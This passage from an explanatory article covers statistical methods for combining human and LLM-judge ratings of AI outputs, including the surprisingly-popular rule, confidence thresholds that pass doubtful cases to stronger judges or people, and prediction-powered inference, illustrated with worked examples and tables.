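The average prediction for "west" is 11.5% (0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 10%). The actual share is 30%, so "west" is surprisingly popular and the rule picks it, although 70% of people said "east". This works because people who know the right answer often know that others will get it wrong, while those who get it wrong expect little disagreement.

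The same thing could happen when raters judge AI answers. If 30% of them notice that a citation is invented, they may realize that most people wouldn't check it and predict that most other raters will miss the error. If nobody notices, the rule can't detect it.

The rule can also overturn a correct majority. Suppose 70% of people give the right answer and expect 80% to agree with them, while the other 30% expect an even split. The average prediction for the right answer is 71%, slightly more than the 70% who chose it, so the rule picks the wrong one.

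Earlier research found that the rule improved group answers to factual questions, such as those about state capitals. Rutchick and colleagues tested it on forecasts, where nobody yet knows the answer. The table shows the share of correct predictions, with the statistical forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight in the last column. "Knowledgeable" people scored high on a quiz about the subject.

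| Events | Majority | Surprisingly popular | Majority of knowledgeable people | Surprisingly popular among knowledgeable people | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games | 53.9% | 51.4% | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| 110 US election races | 79.1% | 80.0% | 79.6% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
| 465 basketball games | 65.9% | 67.3% | – | – | 68.2% |

The basketball forecasters were already knowledgeable. Among knowledgeable people, the rule always did slightly better than the majority, but the gains were small enough to be due to chance. In the elections, for example, the rule got 91 of the 110 races right and the majority got 87.5, counting each tie as half. The rule therefore seems better suited to facts that some raters can check than to outcomes that nobody can know.

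### Passing doubtful cases to a better judge

A developer who can't improve a verdict may still be able to tell when it is unreliable. An obvious warning sign is a narrow majority, but its meaning depends on the task. Lee and Lee (2017), in *The relationship between crowd majority and accuracy for binary decisions*, compared the size of the majority with its accuracy in nine sets of decisions, including these five:

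| Decision | How accurate majorities were |
|---|---|
| Whether a beep or flash was longer than a standard one | Almost always right, even when the majority was small |
| Whether a skin lesion was cancerous (40 dermatologists) | Almost always right when agreement was nearly complete |
| Who would win a football game (45 fans) | Right about 70% of the time when everyone agreed |
| Which player would do better in fantasy football | Right about 60% of the time when experts largely agreed, and no better than chance when fewer than 80% agreed |
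| Where a roulette ball would land | No better than chance, whatever the size of the majority |

A vote of 9 to 1 can therefore be strong evidence about a skin lesion and weak evidence about a game. To interpret the vote, a developer has to measure how often majorities of each size are right on items of the same kind with known answers.

*Trust or Escalate* (2024), by Jung, Brahman and Choi, uses such a measurement to limit the error rate of LLM judges. A judge gives a verdict only when its confidence is above a threshold, and passes every other case to a stronger judge with its own threshold. If no judge is confident enough, the system gives no verdict, and the developer can send the case to a person. The method estimates a judge's confidence by having it imitate several human annotators and measuring how often the imitations agree.

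The guarantee comes from how the developer chooses the threshold. Suppose the judge is allowed to disagree with people on at most 10% of the cases it accepts. The developer collects a random sample of cases that people have labeled and looks at those above a proposed threshold. If the judge disagrees with people on 35 of 500 such cases, the observed rate is 7%, and the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 9%, so the threshold is acceptable. If the judge disagrees on 7 of only 100, the observed rate is still 7%, but the upper limit is about 13%, so the threshold fails.

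Trying many thresholds and keeping one that passed by chance would undermine the guarantee, so the developer tests them in a fixed order, starting with the strictest, and stops at the first that fails. The lowest threshold that passed lets the judge decide as many cases as possible within the limit.

The guarantee applies to the accepted cases as a whole and doesn't identify which verdicts are wrong. If a judge accepts 10,000 cases with an error rate of 7%, about 700 of its verdicts are wrong despite high confidence. Errors that several judges share are especially likely to be accepted, because agreement raises the confidence score.

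Kohli's nine LLM judges were wrong on 9.1% of their unanimous items, so a developer who wanted an error rate below 5% could not have reached it by accepting only unanimous verdicts. A labeled sample would have shown this, and the developer would have had to send even the unanimous cases to someone else. But if the people who labeled the sample had made the same mistakes as the judges, those mistakes would have counted as correct verdicts.

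The guarantee also applies only to cases like those in the sample. If training changes the kinds of answers a model gives, the developer has to collect new labels and choose the threshold again.

### Correcting the average instead

Sometimes a developer only needs to know how often a model is wrong, or which of two models is better. A small number of careful labels can then correct a large number of cheap ratings, a technique that statisticians call *prediction-powered inference*. The corrected estimate is

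average careful label + *λ* × (average cheap rating of the unlabeled items − average cheap rating of the labeled items)

Suppose experts check a random sample of 1,000 answers and find that 10% are wrong. An LLM judge flags 16% of those answers and 15% of 100,000 others, so the sample seems to contain slightly more wrong answers than usual. The estimate of the overall error rate should therefore be a little below 10%. If the difference between the judge's two rates has a weight *λ* of 0.5, the estimate is 10% + 0.5 × (15% − 16%), or 9.5%.

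The judge flags too many answers, but this bias cancels because the sample is random. Apart from chance, the judge's average should be the same for labeled and unlabeled answers. Developers use unchanged reference models to correct for drifting standards in a similar way. Unlike the earlier formula for estimating a failure rate from flags, this one doesn't require the developer to know the judge's false-alarm rate.

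The value of *λ* determines how much the cheap ratings count. With *L* labeled and *U* unlabeled items, the best choice is

*λ* = covariance of careful and cheap ratings / ((1 + *L*/*U*) × variance of cheap ratings)

With this choice, the share of careful labels that the developer saves is

saving = *r*² × *U* / (*L* + *U*)

where *r* is the correlation between careful and cheap ratings of the same item. The saving therefore depends on how good the cheap ratings are on single items.

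The raters in the opening example reported exactly the right error rate, but their flags have a correlation of only 0.22 with the actual errors. Even unlimited ratings from them would reduce the number of careful labels a developer needs by only about 5%. If the developer gave their flags full weight by setting *λ* to 1, the developer would need about 56% more careful labels to match the precision of an estimate that ignored the flags.

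#### How many labels does this save?

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, applied the method to comparisons between machine translation systems. For each text, they calculated the difference between two systems' human scores and the difference between their automatic metric scores, then estimated how many human scores the metric could save. The table shows the average saving across all pairs of systems, assuming many more unlabeled texts than labeled ones.

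| Translation | Systems | Saving with the best metric |
|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 15 | 19% |
| English to German | 14 | 16% |
| English to Russian | 15 | 14% |
| Japanese to English | 17 | 10% |
| Chinese to English | 14 | 9% |

A 16% saving means that a developer using the metric could get the same precision from 840 human-scored texts as from 1,000 without it. This makes the metric useful, but it is still far from replacing human raters.

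A metric that ranks whole systems well may do little to reduce the number of human scores needed. For English-to-German translation, the metric YiSi-1 had a correlation of .90 with human scores when both were averaged for each system, but using it would reduce the number of human scores needed by only about 4%. Averaging removed most of its errors on single texts, but those errors still limit how much it can add to a human score of a particular text.

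The researchers also tested how reliable the estimates were. They treated the average over all the human-scored texts as the truth, then repeatedly drew samples with 20 to 200 human scores and 800 texts with only automatic scores. When they used just the scores from GEMBA, an LLM-based metric, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. After correction with human scores, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human scores alone.

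The usual statistical test can be unreliable with very small samples. In one simulation with 20 labeled texts and two equally good systems, it wrongly found a difference 12.3% of the time, instead of the expected 5%. A test that randomly reverses the signs of the score differences kept the error rate at about 5%.

Having people score both systems on the same texts can save more human ratings than using the best automatic metric, because differences in text difficulty no longer affect the comparison. When the systems were scored on different texts, the variance of the human-only comparison was 16% to 181% higher on average, depending on the dataset.

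Gao and colleagues treat the human scores as correct and don't model disagreement between raters. If the careful raters share a bias, the corrected average will have the same bias. The correction also doesn't change the individual cheap ratings, so a developer who knows that 9.5% of answers are wrong still has to find out which ones.

### What each method delivers

The methods leave different errors behind, so the choice depends on whether the developer needs a verdict, a warning or an average.

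| Method | What the developer gets | What it requires | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending the AI's doubtful cases to people | Better verdicts on those cases | Confidence scores that track accuracy | Mistakes the AI makes with high confidence |
| Dawid–Skene | Better verdicts when raters differ in skill | Many ratings from each rater | Mistakes that most raters share |
| Surprisingly popular rule | Better verdicts when a minority knows the answer | One extra question per item | Cases that nobody gets right |
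| Selective judging | A warning about doubtful cases and a limit on errors among the rest | A random sample with trusted labels | Confident mistakes within the limit |
| Prediction-powered inference | A better average | A random sample with trusted labels | All the mistakes in single ratings |

A developer can combine several of these methods, but labels for doubtful cases can't also serve as the random sample. In Jain and colleagues' study, the AI was wrong on 39.5% of the doubtful sentences, which were sent to people, and on 12.3% of all sentences. An estimate of its overall error rate based only on the doubtful sentences would have been more than three times the actual rate.

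The developer also has to check some of the confident verdicts. In that study, a random sample of 200 would have contained about 15 errors, or roughly 7.6%. Weighting the error rates for the doubtful and confident sentences by their shares of the total, 15% and 85%, gives the correct overall rate of about 12%. These checks would also have shown the developer some of the AI's confident mistakes, which would never have gone to people for review.
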